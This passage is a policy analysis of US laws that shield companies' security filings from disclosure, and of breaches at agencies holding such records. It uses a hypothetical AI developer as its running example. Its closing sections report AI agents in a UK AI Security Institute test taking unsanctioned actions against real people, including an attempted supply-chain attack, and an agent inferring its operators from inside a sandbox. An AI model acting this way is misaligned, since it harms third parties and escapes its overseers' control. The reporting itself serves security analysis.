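In October 2015 the government published recommendations from two federal panels, one of security experts and the other concerned with the select agent rules. The CDC also published a review of its own program. All three called for more transparency. The program released its first annual report, with figures for 2015, on June 30, 2016, and said the report was meant to improve public understanding, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016).

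These reports give totals without identifying the laboratories. A January 2008 summary from the HHS inspector general had likewise described weak access controls and poorly implemented security plans at laboratories it did not name.

| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 276 | 230 |
| Inspections | 181 | 196 |
| Reports of theft | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 | 9 |
| Reports of release | 196 | 273 |
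| Suspended registrations | 3 | 0 |
| Matters referred to the FBI | 12 | 14 |

The breakdowns are often more useful than the totals. The Federal Select Agent Program counts a worker's exposure as a release, and 190 of the 273 releases in 2024 came from unregistered laboratories, such as clinical laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample. After 224 of the releases, institutions offered medical checks or treatment to 945 people, 876 of whom worked at unregistered sites. None fell ill. The breakdown shows that much of the exposure happens outside the laboratories the program inspects, and publishing it does not help a thief.

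The FBI referrals show that most security problems were minor. Nine of the 14 referrals concerned losses. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying samples without updating the inventory. The remaining five referrals included a trespasser who never reached a registered area and a suspected phishing email.

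The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) also publishes figures on its own speed, including a June summary of how promptly it sent laboratories their inspection reports in 2025. Companies that submit security files might want similar figures from their reviewer, since a slow report leaves a flaw unfixed for longer.

Totals do not show whether nine losses came from nine laboratories or from one careless one, so the public cannot press a particular institution to improve. They also omit incidents that nobody reports. The program cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most institutions follow the rules, but the number can also be small because problems go unreported. If the program had published a report for 2006, its count would have left out the unreported infection at Texas A&M.

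The method also hides less as the group gets smaller. According to the 2024 report, eight institutions had approval for level 4 work, of which five were federal, two academic and one private. Any figure broken down by ownership at that level would therefore identify the private institution. A group of 230 gives real cover, but the group of five laboratories in GAO's study did not, and there are about as few frontier developers. A reviewing agency could safely publish how many inspections it had carried out, but if it reported that one developer had failed a test of its defences against insiders, reporters would quickly try to work out which one.

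### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of these records closed. In 2008, a federal commission on weapons of mass destruction argued that terrorists could isolate dangerous pathogens from nature but would generally find it easier to steal a well-studied strain from a laboratory, according to GAO's 2009 report. A record showing which laboratory holds which strain, and how well the laboratory guards it, would therefore help terrorists obtain one.

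Confidentiality may also bring in more reports. GAO's 2007 testimony cites the view that laboratories hide infections for fear of bad publicity and lost research grants. Experts told GAO that some personal anonymity would help, as in the US system for aviation incidents, where analysts learn from mistakes without attributing them to individuals.

The Texas A&M case fits this argument only in part. Federal law already kept notices to the CDC secret, and the university still did not send one. But a notice would have created campus records that Texas law might have made available to requesters, so the university could not count on secrecy. Publishing what went wrong while withholding individual workers' names would address the experts' point without hiding a laboratory's record.

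### Thefts and attacks after a release

The press, watchdog and GAO accounts of these disclosures describe no theft or attack that resulted from one, which is some evidence that disclosure was less dangerous than predicted. In 2008, for example, newspapers identified a San Antonio laboratory with an outside window looking into the room where staff handled deadly germs, and no resulting disaster is on record.

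The absence of thefts after these disclosures does not count for much, because there are so few cases. Texas A&M, Georgia State and San Antonio are the three named laboratories whose weaknesses became widely known in 2007 and 2008. Even if each disclosure had carried an even chance of leading to a theft, all three would have escaped one time in eight. Agencies also redacted what they disclosed, releasing few of the details a thief would most want, so the record makes full openness look safer than it would have been.

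A theft could also have happened without anyone linking it to a record, or without anyone noticing. Texas A&M failed to report missing vials, and several of the losses in 2024 were gaps in the paperwork that staff later explained. A thief who took a small sample from a badly kept inventory might leave only a similar gap. Model weights are even harder to keep track of, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

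The anthrax attack that prompted the 2002 law apparently did not depend on leaked information. Prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, with the murders when he died by suicide in July 2008. Fort Detrick was one of the three laboratories where GAO found strong perimeter security. If prosecutors were right, the killer worked inside the laboratory, and neither a fence nor a ban on disclosure would have made a difference.

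## Court rulings and general laws on security records, 2002 to 2026

The 2002 pathogen law protects only the laboratories it regulates, though some other industries have their own laws. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (July 2026) lists the withholding statutes that courts have accepted. They include the pathogen law, an aviation security law and a law on safeguards for nuclear material, but none written for AI developers. Protection for an AI developer's security file therefore depends on general rules, which the Supreme Court and Congress have changed several times since 2002.

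### Milner and the loss of Exemption 2

For thirty years agencies could easily withhold sensitive security records under Exemption 2, which covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let an agency use it to withhold a surveillance training manual for agents. The court reasoned that the exemption should cover any mainly internal document whose release would significantly help people get round the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2", and the narrower one, about matters such as parking and sick leave, "Low 2".

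The Supreme Court ended High 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, a resident of the Puget Sound area in Washington State, had asked the Navy in 2003 and 2004 for the data and maps it used to store explosives at a base on Indian Island. The data gave the minimum distances between stores needed to keep one explosion from setting off the next, and some maps showed the effects of hypothetical blasts. The Navy refused, and two lower courts upheld the refusal. The appeals court thought the information would show a terrorist which targets to hit.

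Justice Elena Kagan, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that "personnel" refers to human resources, as it does in "personnel department". A map of explosions has nothing to do with hiring, pay or discipline, so Exemption 2 did not apply. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because courts had used the broader reading for thirty years. Kagan replied that agencies had sometimes abused that reading, as when the Forest Service wrongly cited Exemption 2 to withhold information about birds' nesting sites.

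The Court accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in keeping the maps secret. It noted that the government can classify a document even after someone has requested it, that Congress can pass a law allowing records to be withheld, and that Exemption 7 protects law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life.

For AI developers, the ruling matters most because it affects documents that the reviewing agency writes itself. Larkfield's file was never an internal rule of the agency, so High 2 might not have covered it. The agency's guide for inspectors and its plans for simulated attacks would have fit High 2 much better. Since 2011 the agency has needed another ground for withholding them. Exemption 7 is the obvious one, but it covers only records compiled "for law enforcement purposes". Justice Samuel Alito argued in a separate opinion that these purposes include preventing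 crime and maintaining security. The majority left the Navy's Exemption 7 claim to the lower court. An agency that can punish developers would probably have a better claim to the exemption than one that only advises them.

### The military statute that followed

Milner never got the maps he wanted because, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*, the military labelled them "critical infrastructure security information" under a law Congress passed in response to the ruling. He then ended the lawsuit after receiving a few other records and the Navy's promise to pay over $75,000 towards his legal costs.

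That law is section 130e in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Congress enacted it in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2012 to restore protection that *Milner* had removed, as the Department of Defense (2018) confirmed in a proposal to extend the law. To withhold a record, the Secretary of Defense must determine in writing that it contains the protected kind of information and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the interest in preventing it. Anyone may ask to see the determination and the reasons for it.

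A law modelled on section 130e would protect an AI developer's unrepaired flaws more clearly than one modelled on the pathogen law, because section 130e covers information that would reveal weaknesses. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130e* summarises the protected information as sensitive unclassified details, such as vulnerability assessments, revealing vulnerabilities that could seriously disrupt or damage the department's operations, property or facilities if exploited.

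Under the section, protected information that the department gives to a state or local government also stays under the department's control and is exempt from state disclosure laws. That rule would have settled the Texas disputes over pathogen records, in which public access depended on the state's own law.

Larkfield could benefit only if its weaknesses were also weaknesses of the military, for example because the armed forces ran one of its models. A draft bill for the fiscal 2027 budget, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, would create a broader section 130f for unclassified information that reveals vulnerabilities in defence operations or programs. Its explanatory notes describe this as information that the department generates, so a private company's filing might still not be covered.

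The draft may also be flawed because it cites only FOIA as a whole. Since 2009, FOIA has required new withholding statutes to cite Exemption 3 specifically, as Section 130e does. A similar law for AI would have to meet the same requirement.

### Argus Leader and business information

The Supreme Court narrowed Exemption 2 and later widened Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. The Exemption 4 case began when *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the federal food stamp program. Under a 1974 test, an agency could withhold information a company was required to submit if release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect in the future. According to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), the district court found that release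 would probably cause some commercial harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association intervened and appealed.

The Supreme Court sided with the grocers by six votes to three on June 24, 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Neil Gorsuch found no harm test in the ordinary meaning of "confidential". He held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

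This makes Exemption 4 the strongest general protection for a security file. According to the Department of Justice guide to the exemption, information counts as commercial if the company has a commercial interest in it, and courts have applied this to descriptions of how a corporation ran its compliance program. One court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold even the names of companies that had joined a pilot security program. Larkfield's alarm threshold and test results would probably qualify.

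The protection still depends on how the company handles each fact. Courts look at who inside the company can read a document, whether the company marks it as confidential, and whether the same fact is already public. They want a sworn statement from someone with knowledge, and one court rejected an agency's general impression of how an industry treated its data. Another refused to protect a street address that a business had put on its own website. If Larkfield advertises its encryption and has announced its Ohio data centre, it has probably lost protection for entry 1 and part of entry 2.

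Three uncertainties remain.

The Court did not decide whether the government has to promise secrecy, because the Agriculture Department's regulations already promised it. Later that year, the Justice Department advised that a company does not currently need such a promise when it submits the information, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader*. A later court could disagree, so a developer would be wise to get the promise in writing before it sends the information.

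**Records the agency writes.** Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from outside sources. Government summaries of a company's data usually qualify. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit also protected federal inspectors' observations about the size, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins. But in 1999 a federal court in Washington refused to let an agency withhold its own audit, because the audit was a government analysis that did more than restate what the company had supplied. Larkfield's entry 5 is fairly safe, since Larkfield hired the testers and reported the result. If the agency's own testers had found the way in through the backup service, a court could protect the finding, as in the raisin case, or refuse to, as in the audit case. Agencies might once have tried to withhold such a record under High 2.

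**A 2016 amendment to FOIA has brought back a harm requirement.** It bars an agency from using an optional exemption unless the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law prohibits release. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* explains that Congress was worried about agencies overusing their discretion, and that the rule does not affect Exemption 3. An agency met the standard in August 2026, when a district court upheld the withholding of documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to support a climate-friendly beef label. The court found that release would foreseeably cause competitive harm, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026).

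A reviewing agency could easily argue that releasing entry 6 would harm Larkfield, because a thief might take its most valuable product. Withholding entry 5 would be harder to justify after the repair in March, when the main remaining harm is embarrassment. The public might therefore eventually get to read entry 5 under this rule, which it could not do under the pathogen law.

Exemption 4 by itself lets agencies choose whether to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act limits that choice. The Act is a criminal law that generally forbids federal employees to reveal confidential business information unless another law authorizes it. An agency would usually need such authorization before publishing Larkfield's file.

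### The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in November 2002, as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. The government wanted to know about weaknesses in power grids, water systems and telephone networks, most of which private companies own. The companies feared that anything they disclosed would reach competitors, journalists and people suing them. The act offered them secrecy in return for disclosing weaknesses, much like the exemption Swire had criticised a year earlier.

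The company must submit the information voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security and include a written statement that it expects protection under the act. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure, which means systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. Audits, security tests and vulnerability assessments count if they are not already public. Material the department accepts becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, or PCII.

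PCII is exempt from FOIA, and federal employees who knowingly disclose it without authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and fired. Officials may still use PCII in criminal investigations and show it to Congress or GAO.

States and cities that receive PCII from the federal government also may not release it under their own records laws. In 2009 a California appeals court held that this bar applies to governments that receive PCII, not to those that submit it. The court ruled against Santa Clara County, which had sent the department its digital map of land parcels and then cited the federal protection to refuse a request for the map.

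If a company submits PCII in good faith, no government authority may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A regulator can freely use the same facts if it obtains them independently, which in practice means carrying out its own inspection or demanding the information under its own powers.

Larkfield would have trouble qualifying. The act excludes information a company submits as the basis for a licence or permit, or during a regulatory proceeding, so a file that an AI law required would probably not count. A file sent under a voluntary program might, but only if it went to the Department of Homeland Security, and a developer may be dealing with a different agency.

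The definition of critical infrastructure is another obstacle, because a thief who copies model weights does not disable or destroy anything. Larkfield could reply that the government treats information technology as a critical sector and that the act also covers information about the "compromise" of critical systems. That argument would be stronger if hospitals or banks depended on Larkfield's models every day, although the danger to them would come from an outage, not a theft.

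The act's terms clearly bar release under FOIA, but the Department of Justice list includes nothing from Title 6 of the U.S. Code, where Congress placed both this act and the 2015 law described below. The list omits statutes that no court has yet considered, so their absence does not suggest that a judge would reject them. However, a developer relying on either would have little case law to cite.

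### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the second information-sharing law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, in December 2015 so that companies could exchange warnings about attacks with the government and with each other without fear of being sued. Lawyers call it CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

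The act protects two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, or the harm an attack caused. A defensive measure is something a company applies to an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. Federal agencies must withhold both from FOIA requesters, and state and local records laws do not apply to either.

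Only part of Larkfield's file fits these definitions. The open flaw in entry 6 is a security vulnerability, and entry 5 describes a way of defeating a control. The alarm in entry 4 is a defensive measure, and the encryption in entry 1 probably is too. The location of the data centres and the number of employees with access describe the company more than any threat, so entries 2 and 3 would need Exemption 4.

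The act is also a poor basis for a security review, for two reasons. First, governments generally may not use what they receive under it to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action, though they can use it to inform cybersecurity rules. An agency that learned of the backup flaw this way could not use it to penalise Larkfield. Second, the act is meant to spread warnings quickly, and the Department of Homeland Security automatically passes indicators to six other federal bodies, including the departments of Defense, Energy and the Treasury. This makes sense for the signature of a virus that is attacking everyone, but sharing a flaw that exists only at Larkfield creates six more copies that a thief could steal.

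### Lapses and renewals, 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the act a ten-year life. It has since let the protections lapse twice.

| Date | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original ten years ended | Lapse of about six weeks |
| November 12, 2025 | The bill ending the government shutdown extended the act to January 30, 2026 | Back in force |
| January 30, 2026 | The extension ended | Lapse of four days |
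| February 3, 2026 | A spending law extended the act to September 30, 2026 | Back in force, with the renewal backdated to September 30, 2025 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill moved the date to December 11, 2026 | No lapse |

Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* gives the dates for the first lapse. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* gives the January expiry date, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the backdating. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the latest extension.

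During the first lapse, Mayer Brown (2025) explained that the act still protected information companies had shared before it expired, but not information shared afterward. For a record received in October 2025, an official would have had to decide whether to withhold it under Exemption 4 or another general ground.

The February law closed that gap retroactively, but a company deciding in October whether to report a flaw could not have known that Congress would do so. A retroactive law also cannot undo the release of a record that an agency has already made public.

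Another lapse was possible in December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress at the start of November to renew the act for ten years in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share warnings faster. The House version of the bill included the renewal, but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wanted limits on the cybersecurity agency in return, because he says it has threatened free speech. Trump administration officials asked for a simple extension. They have an interest in renewal because the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws appears to depend on the act, as Protect Democracy (2026) contends in a lawsuit.

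If the act expired on December 11, it would not protect a report that Larkfield filed in January about the flaw in its backup service. Neither Larkfield nor the government could count on a later Congress to backdate the law again.

### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Who is bound | What is covered | Does it displace state records laws? | Can the protection lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen law, subsection (h) | Four federal departments and certain other federal agencies | Registration papers, security measures and incident notices of laboratories with select agents | No | No end date |
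| Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader* | All federal agencies, which may withhold; the Trade Secrets Act also restricts their staff | Business information that its owner keeps private | No | No end date, but the company can lose it by making the information public |
| Section 130e | Department of Defense, and states that receive its records | Weaknesses in defence infrastructure, after a written decision | Yes | No end date |
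| PCII program | Federal officials, and states and cities that receive the information | Security information about critical infrastructure that a company volunteers | Yes, for recipients | No end date |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Federal, state, tribal and local governments | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Yes | Yes, on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it; information shared earlier stays protected |

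## Break-ins at agencies that held others' security records, 2015 to 2026

None of these laws prevents hackers from stealing files from an agency's server, so a developer also has to consider how well the agency protects its own computers. In January 2024, someone broke into a US government system that stored chemical plants' descriptions of their own defences and weaknesses. This is the closest known parallel to a theft of AI developers' security files from an agency.

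### The chemical plants' files

The system was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). It belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps protect government and industry networks. Under an antiterrorism program, plants that held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to report to the government through CSAT. In a June 20, 2024, letter to the plants, CISA (2024) listed the documents the intruder might have reached.

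| Document | What it described | Closest entries in the Larkfield file |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | The site's layout, its chemicals and how it stored them | 2 (sites) |
| Security Vulnerability Assessment | The plant's most important assets and its weaknesses, such as poor training or too few resources | 5 and 6 (test result, open flaw) |
| Site Security Plan | Security measures in place or planned | 1 and 4 (encryption, alarm) |
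| Personnel Surety submissions | Names, birth dates and sometimes passport numbers of people with access to restricted areas | 3 (readers), in far more detail |
| User accounts | Names, job titles and business contact details of people who used the tool | None |

The program had its own secrecy category for this material, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, and staff at the plants needed authorisation to see it.

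The intruder got in through a device, made by the software company Ivanti, that lets staff connect to a network remotely. Shortly before, Ivanti had reported that attackers, including Chinese state actors, were exploiting flaws in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chemical Facilities Warned of Possible Data Exfiltration Following CISA Breach*. CISA did not identify the intruder in its letter.

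The intruder installed a webshell, a program that lets an outsider run commands on a machine over the internet, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed suspicious activity on January 26, three days after the intrusion began, and took the system offline. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted everything in CSAT with AES-256, a strong standard cipher, and wrote that the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys.

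That is a fairly good outcome, and it follows Kerckhoffs's advice, since a thief who copied the encrypted files would have needed the key to read them. But the investigators worked for CISA and its parent department, so this is an agency's judgment of its own system. CISA even called the event an "attempted intrusion" in the same letter that described the webshell. Reviewers at any agency also have to decrypt files to read them, so an intruder who stole a reviewer's login, or stayed long enough to find the keys, might have read the files as well. Noticing the intruder within three days probably mattered as much as the encryption.

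Reporters broke the story of the break-in in March 2024, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA's letter to the plants came 146 days after the agency noticed the intruder.

A delay like that would leave Larkfield's old alarm threshold in use for months. If someone had stolen its file in late January and the agency had sent a warning in late June, the thief could have used the flaw in the backup service until its repair in March, about three months before the warning arrived. CISA advised the plants to fix weaknesses "according to their normal procedures", which was reasonable if nobody had copied anything but would have been far too slow if somebody had.

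CISA also had trouble warning the people whom the plants had submitted for terrorism checks, because it had no authority to collect their addresses. It asked the plants to pass on the warning, voluntarily and without payment, or to give CISA the contact details so that it could do so. Collecting less information had limited what a thief could learn about these people, but it also made them harder to warn. An agency reviewing AI developers could avoid this problem by keeping a security contact at each company, stored apart from the files.

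The program behind CSAT expired in July 2023, six months before the break-in, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. CISA's letter covers documents that plants had submitted since June 2007, so the agency was holding up to sixteen years of security documents for a program it no longer had authority to run. It may have kept them because Congress could have revived the program, and because agencies generally can't destroy federal records whenever they like. But during those six months the plants got no benefit from inspection and still risked having their documents stolen. If a law on AI developers expired in the same way, the government would still hold their files unless Congress also said what should happen to them.

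### The BioWatch portal

CISA had an alarm that worked, but another part of DHS ran a website for years with known security vulnerabilities and apparently nobody monitoring it.

The BioWatch program samples the air in US cities for biological weapons. The government set it up in 2003, after the anthrax attacks, and by 2017 it had about 600 detectors and collection devices in more than 30 cities. Staff collect samples every day and take them to laboratories. Federal, state and local officials used a web portal to share results and plans for responding to an attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave the program to its Office of Health Affairs in 2007, and from that year the office hosted the portal on a ".org" address outside the department's firewall.

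*Office of Health Affairs Has Not Implemented An Effective Privacy Management Program* (2017), an audit by the DHS inspector general, explains why the office kept the portal outside the firewall. The office had considered moving it inside, but local officials objected because other government officials could then have opened their response plans without their knowledge or consent. The local officials had kept their plans private, and they supplied most of the material, about 90 percent by one official's estimate.

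The local officials had reason to worry about onward sharing, since a plan stored on a department server might well have been passed on. But their solution made an outside attack easier. AI developers could face the same choice. A company that doesn't trust an agency to keep its file in one office may prefer a separate portal run by a contractor, and that portal may be less protected than the agency's own network.

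Government Executive's *The Government’s Bioterror-Response Website May Be Leaking Sensitive Data* (2018) reports that Harry Jackson, the security manager for the BioWatch system, warned his superiors in 2016 that the system's website was not secure enough for the information people posted on it. He had also found five connected subdomains, each with its own weaknesses. Jackson said his superiors were not interested.

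In November 2016 the inspector general received a complaint that the portal held classified information that might have leaked. The department's security office tested the site in December and again, more thoroughly, in March and April 2017. It found no classified information. It did find critical flaws that might have let a remote attacker without a login gain greater control of the system, and others that might have let one run code on it or expose sensitive information.

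The press reported the details in 2019. SecurityInfoWatch's *Sensitive data from DHS bioterror defense program was easily accessible online* describes an audit completed in January 2017, which may be the write-up of the December test. The auditors found weak encryption that made the site "extremely prone" to attack and no sign of protective monitoring. Anyone could find the site with a search engine, but reading the sensitive material required a username and password.

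It is unknown whether anyone stole anything, because monitoring was lacking. CISA looked for traces of copying in CSAT and found none, which is some evidence that nothing was copied. If nobody was recording who visited the BioWatch portal, a theft there would probably have left no trace.

The audit also shows how an agency can misjudge the sensitivity of what it holds. Under department policy, staff rate each system by the harm a leak would do, and the rating determines which controls the system needs. The Office of Health Affairs rated the portal "low" for confidentiality. The department's privacy office thought it should be "moderate" because it contained names and work email addresses, but the health office's chief information officer did not consider work contact details personal information. The portal also held cities' response plans and the results of tests for biological agents, which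 an attacker planning a release would have wanted far more than the contact details in dispute.

The office was one of the department's smallest, with about 100 staff. Several key positions had changed hands, and its privacy officer lacked the authority and resources to do the job. The chief information officer, who arrived in January 2017, had not read the portal's privacy assessment closely and did not know that the department considered the system privacy-sensitive. The office accepted all eleven of the auditors' recommendations. By July 2017, ten years after taking over the program, it was working to move the portal behind the firewall.

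### The break-ins of 2026

Reports of break-ins at US agencies came close together in the autumn of 2026. In most cases, the public still does not know what the intruders got.

| Body | Date of report | What the system held | What the intruders took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Manpower Data Center (Pentagon) | Early October | Military personnel records | Personal data on about 3 million people |
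| Department of Homeland Security | October 29 | Staff and contractor records | Records on more than 41,000 people |
| Department of Agriculture | November 19 | Several department systems | Unclear |
| FBI | November 23 | Wanted and missing people, stolen property | Unclear |
| CIA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | November 24 | Unclassified intelligence system | Unclear |
| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (Treasury) | November 25 | Banks' reports | Not disclosed |

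The Pentagon break-in is the most worrying because it lasted so long. *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that intruders were inside the military's human resources unit for nine months before anyone noticed in July. They took personal data, including Social Security numbers, of current and former service members and their families. *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also put the period at roughly nine months. Letters to the people affected went out around September. An intruder who spent nine months inside Larkfield's reviewing agency from January would have seen the flaw in the backup service for as long as it remained, and would still have been there when Larkfield filed an update.

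Of the six agencies, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, most resembles one that reviews AI developers, because it collects reports that companies must file by law. After the hack, it took systems offline and gave the affected financial institutions more time to report. DiMolfetta (2026) explains in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that FinCEN did not disclose what information the attackers might have reached. Such a break-in can interrupt reviews as well as expose files. A developer that had just found a serious flaw might have to delay its report or send it through an improvised channel with weaker protection.

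The Agriculture Department, which receives some of pathogen laboratories' security plans, took several systems offline after its security staff found what an internal email called "a security incident". At the time of the report, it was not clear who was responsible or whether any data had left its systems, according to *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

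Police across the United States use the FBI database to look up wanted people, missing persons and stolen property. President Trump acknowledged that it had been hacked and suggested the hack could reveal information about investigations he had criticised, but the scope of the hack remained unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*). A database with so many users has many logins for an attacker to steal. A reviewing agency could avoid this weakness because only a few people need to read its security files.

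The breach of an unclassified system that the CIA shares with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence offers some support for keeping the most dangerous material on separate networks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach, and another said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. The claim that classified systems were unaffected rests on one anonymous source speaking soon after the event. Still, if the government classified a developer's file, Exemption 1 would cover it and it would sit on better-guarded networks. But fewer reviewers could read it, and Larkfield's own engineers might need clearances to discuss the findings.

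A group calling itself the Department of Peace, which said it opposed immigration enforcement, released the DHS records. The group claimed to have obtained records on employees and contractors, including contact details and sensitive job information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DHS personnel leak exposes contact details and sensitive job information*). These were not companies' filings, but DHS receives companies' security information under both information-sharing laws, and a list of who works there and what they do would help someone choose an official to bribe or deceive.

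### Why known break-ins give no rate

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how likely an agency is to lose a file. US agencies have had other break-ins since 2015, and the publicly known ones came to light in different and rather accidental ways. Reporters revealed the CSAT intrusion, a complaint led auditors to BioWatch, and activists publicised the DHS leak themselves. A careful spy would keep a theft secret, so it could be missing from the public record. There is also no public list of all the agencies that hold companies' security files, so the number of cases can't be turned into a rate.

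The sample also makes agencies that monitor their networks look worse, because they detect more of their intrusions. An agency that noticed three of four intrusions would have three on the public record, while one that noticed one of ten would have only one. CSAT and BioWatch roughly fit this pattern. CISA monitored CSAT, so it has a confirmed intrusion on its record, whereas the BioWatch portal has only a list of flaws.

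Four of the six reports in the table appeared within a week in November 2026, and this cluster is hard to interpret for the same reason. Attackers may have become more active, agencies may have started looking harder after the Pentagon's discovery, or journalists may have been paying more attention. All three probably contributed.

Testing every agency that holds such files against the same checklist would give better evidence. GAO tested the perimeter security of five high-containment laboratories this way in 2008. Before handing over a file, a developer could then find out whether the agency encrypts it, who can read it, and how quickly anyone would notice an intruder. This is more useful to the developer than knowing how often thieves succeed, which the tests would not measure.

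### The UK AI Security Institute's own security

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models from several companies, sometimes before release, has had security trouble of its own. According to AISI, during a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October the institute published an investigation into why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through the software or suppliers it depends on. It also published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

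Nobody stole a developer's file in this incident, but the institute's tests harmed third parties, which showed that the institute could not always contain the models it was testing. In an earlier experiment, in April 2026, the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name from inside the sandbox, inferred who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

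That gives a reviewing agency a risk that a pathogen inspector does not have. If staff stored Larkfield's security file on the platform where they tested Larkfield's model, or a competitor's, the model might find the file. It would behave like an insider, but it could read everything it had access to in minutes. The simple remedy is to keep security files and model testing on separate systems with separate staff accounts, and a developer could ask for that before it sends anything.

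The institute deserves some credit for making these episodes public, whereas the CDC refused for some time to admit that it had suspended one of its own laboratories. In July 2026 the institute also reported that its engineers had used advanced AI models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Nobody seems to have run a similar check on BioWatch before the complaint.

A small staff is a difficulty for any new reviewer. In May 2024 the institute, then the AI Safety Institute, reported that its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers. That figure is more than two years old, and the team may have grown since. A young body with a few dozen specialists has to judge companies' security, run its own tests and defend its own network. The Office of Health Affairs had about 100 people and managed only part of that kind of work. Regulators in the European Union,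 who have their own confidentiality duties, face the same problem.

### AI attackers and old systems

The same institute has produced the best evidence that attacks on agencies are getting easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

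The network was not an easy target otherwise. The institute spent five months building it with a security firm, followed many of the usual best practices and did not plant a weak path for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). CISA took three days to notice the intruder in a system it was watching.

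Agencies that don't monitor their systems and have put off repairs have the most reason to worry. CSAT had staff who spotted the intruder and cut off the system. Zero Energy had nobody doing that, so the test provides little evidence of how a model would fare against an alert team. Zero Energy was much more like the BioWatch portal, which also lacked monitoring. The portal had critical flaws that ordinary testing could find, while Zero Energy's builders had tried to leave none. An agency that has put off repairs because few people had the skill or patience to attack an obscure government website has been relying on a barrier that attackers can now overcome for a few hundred dollars.

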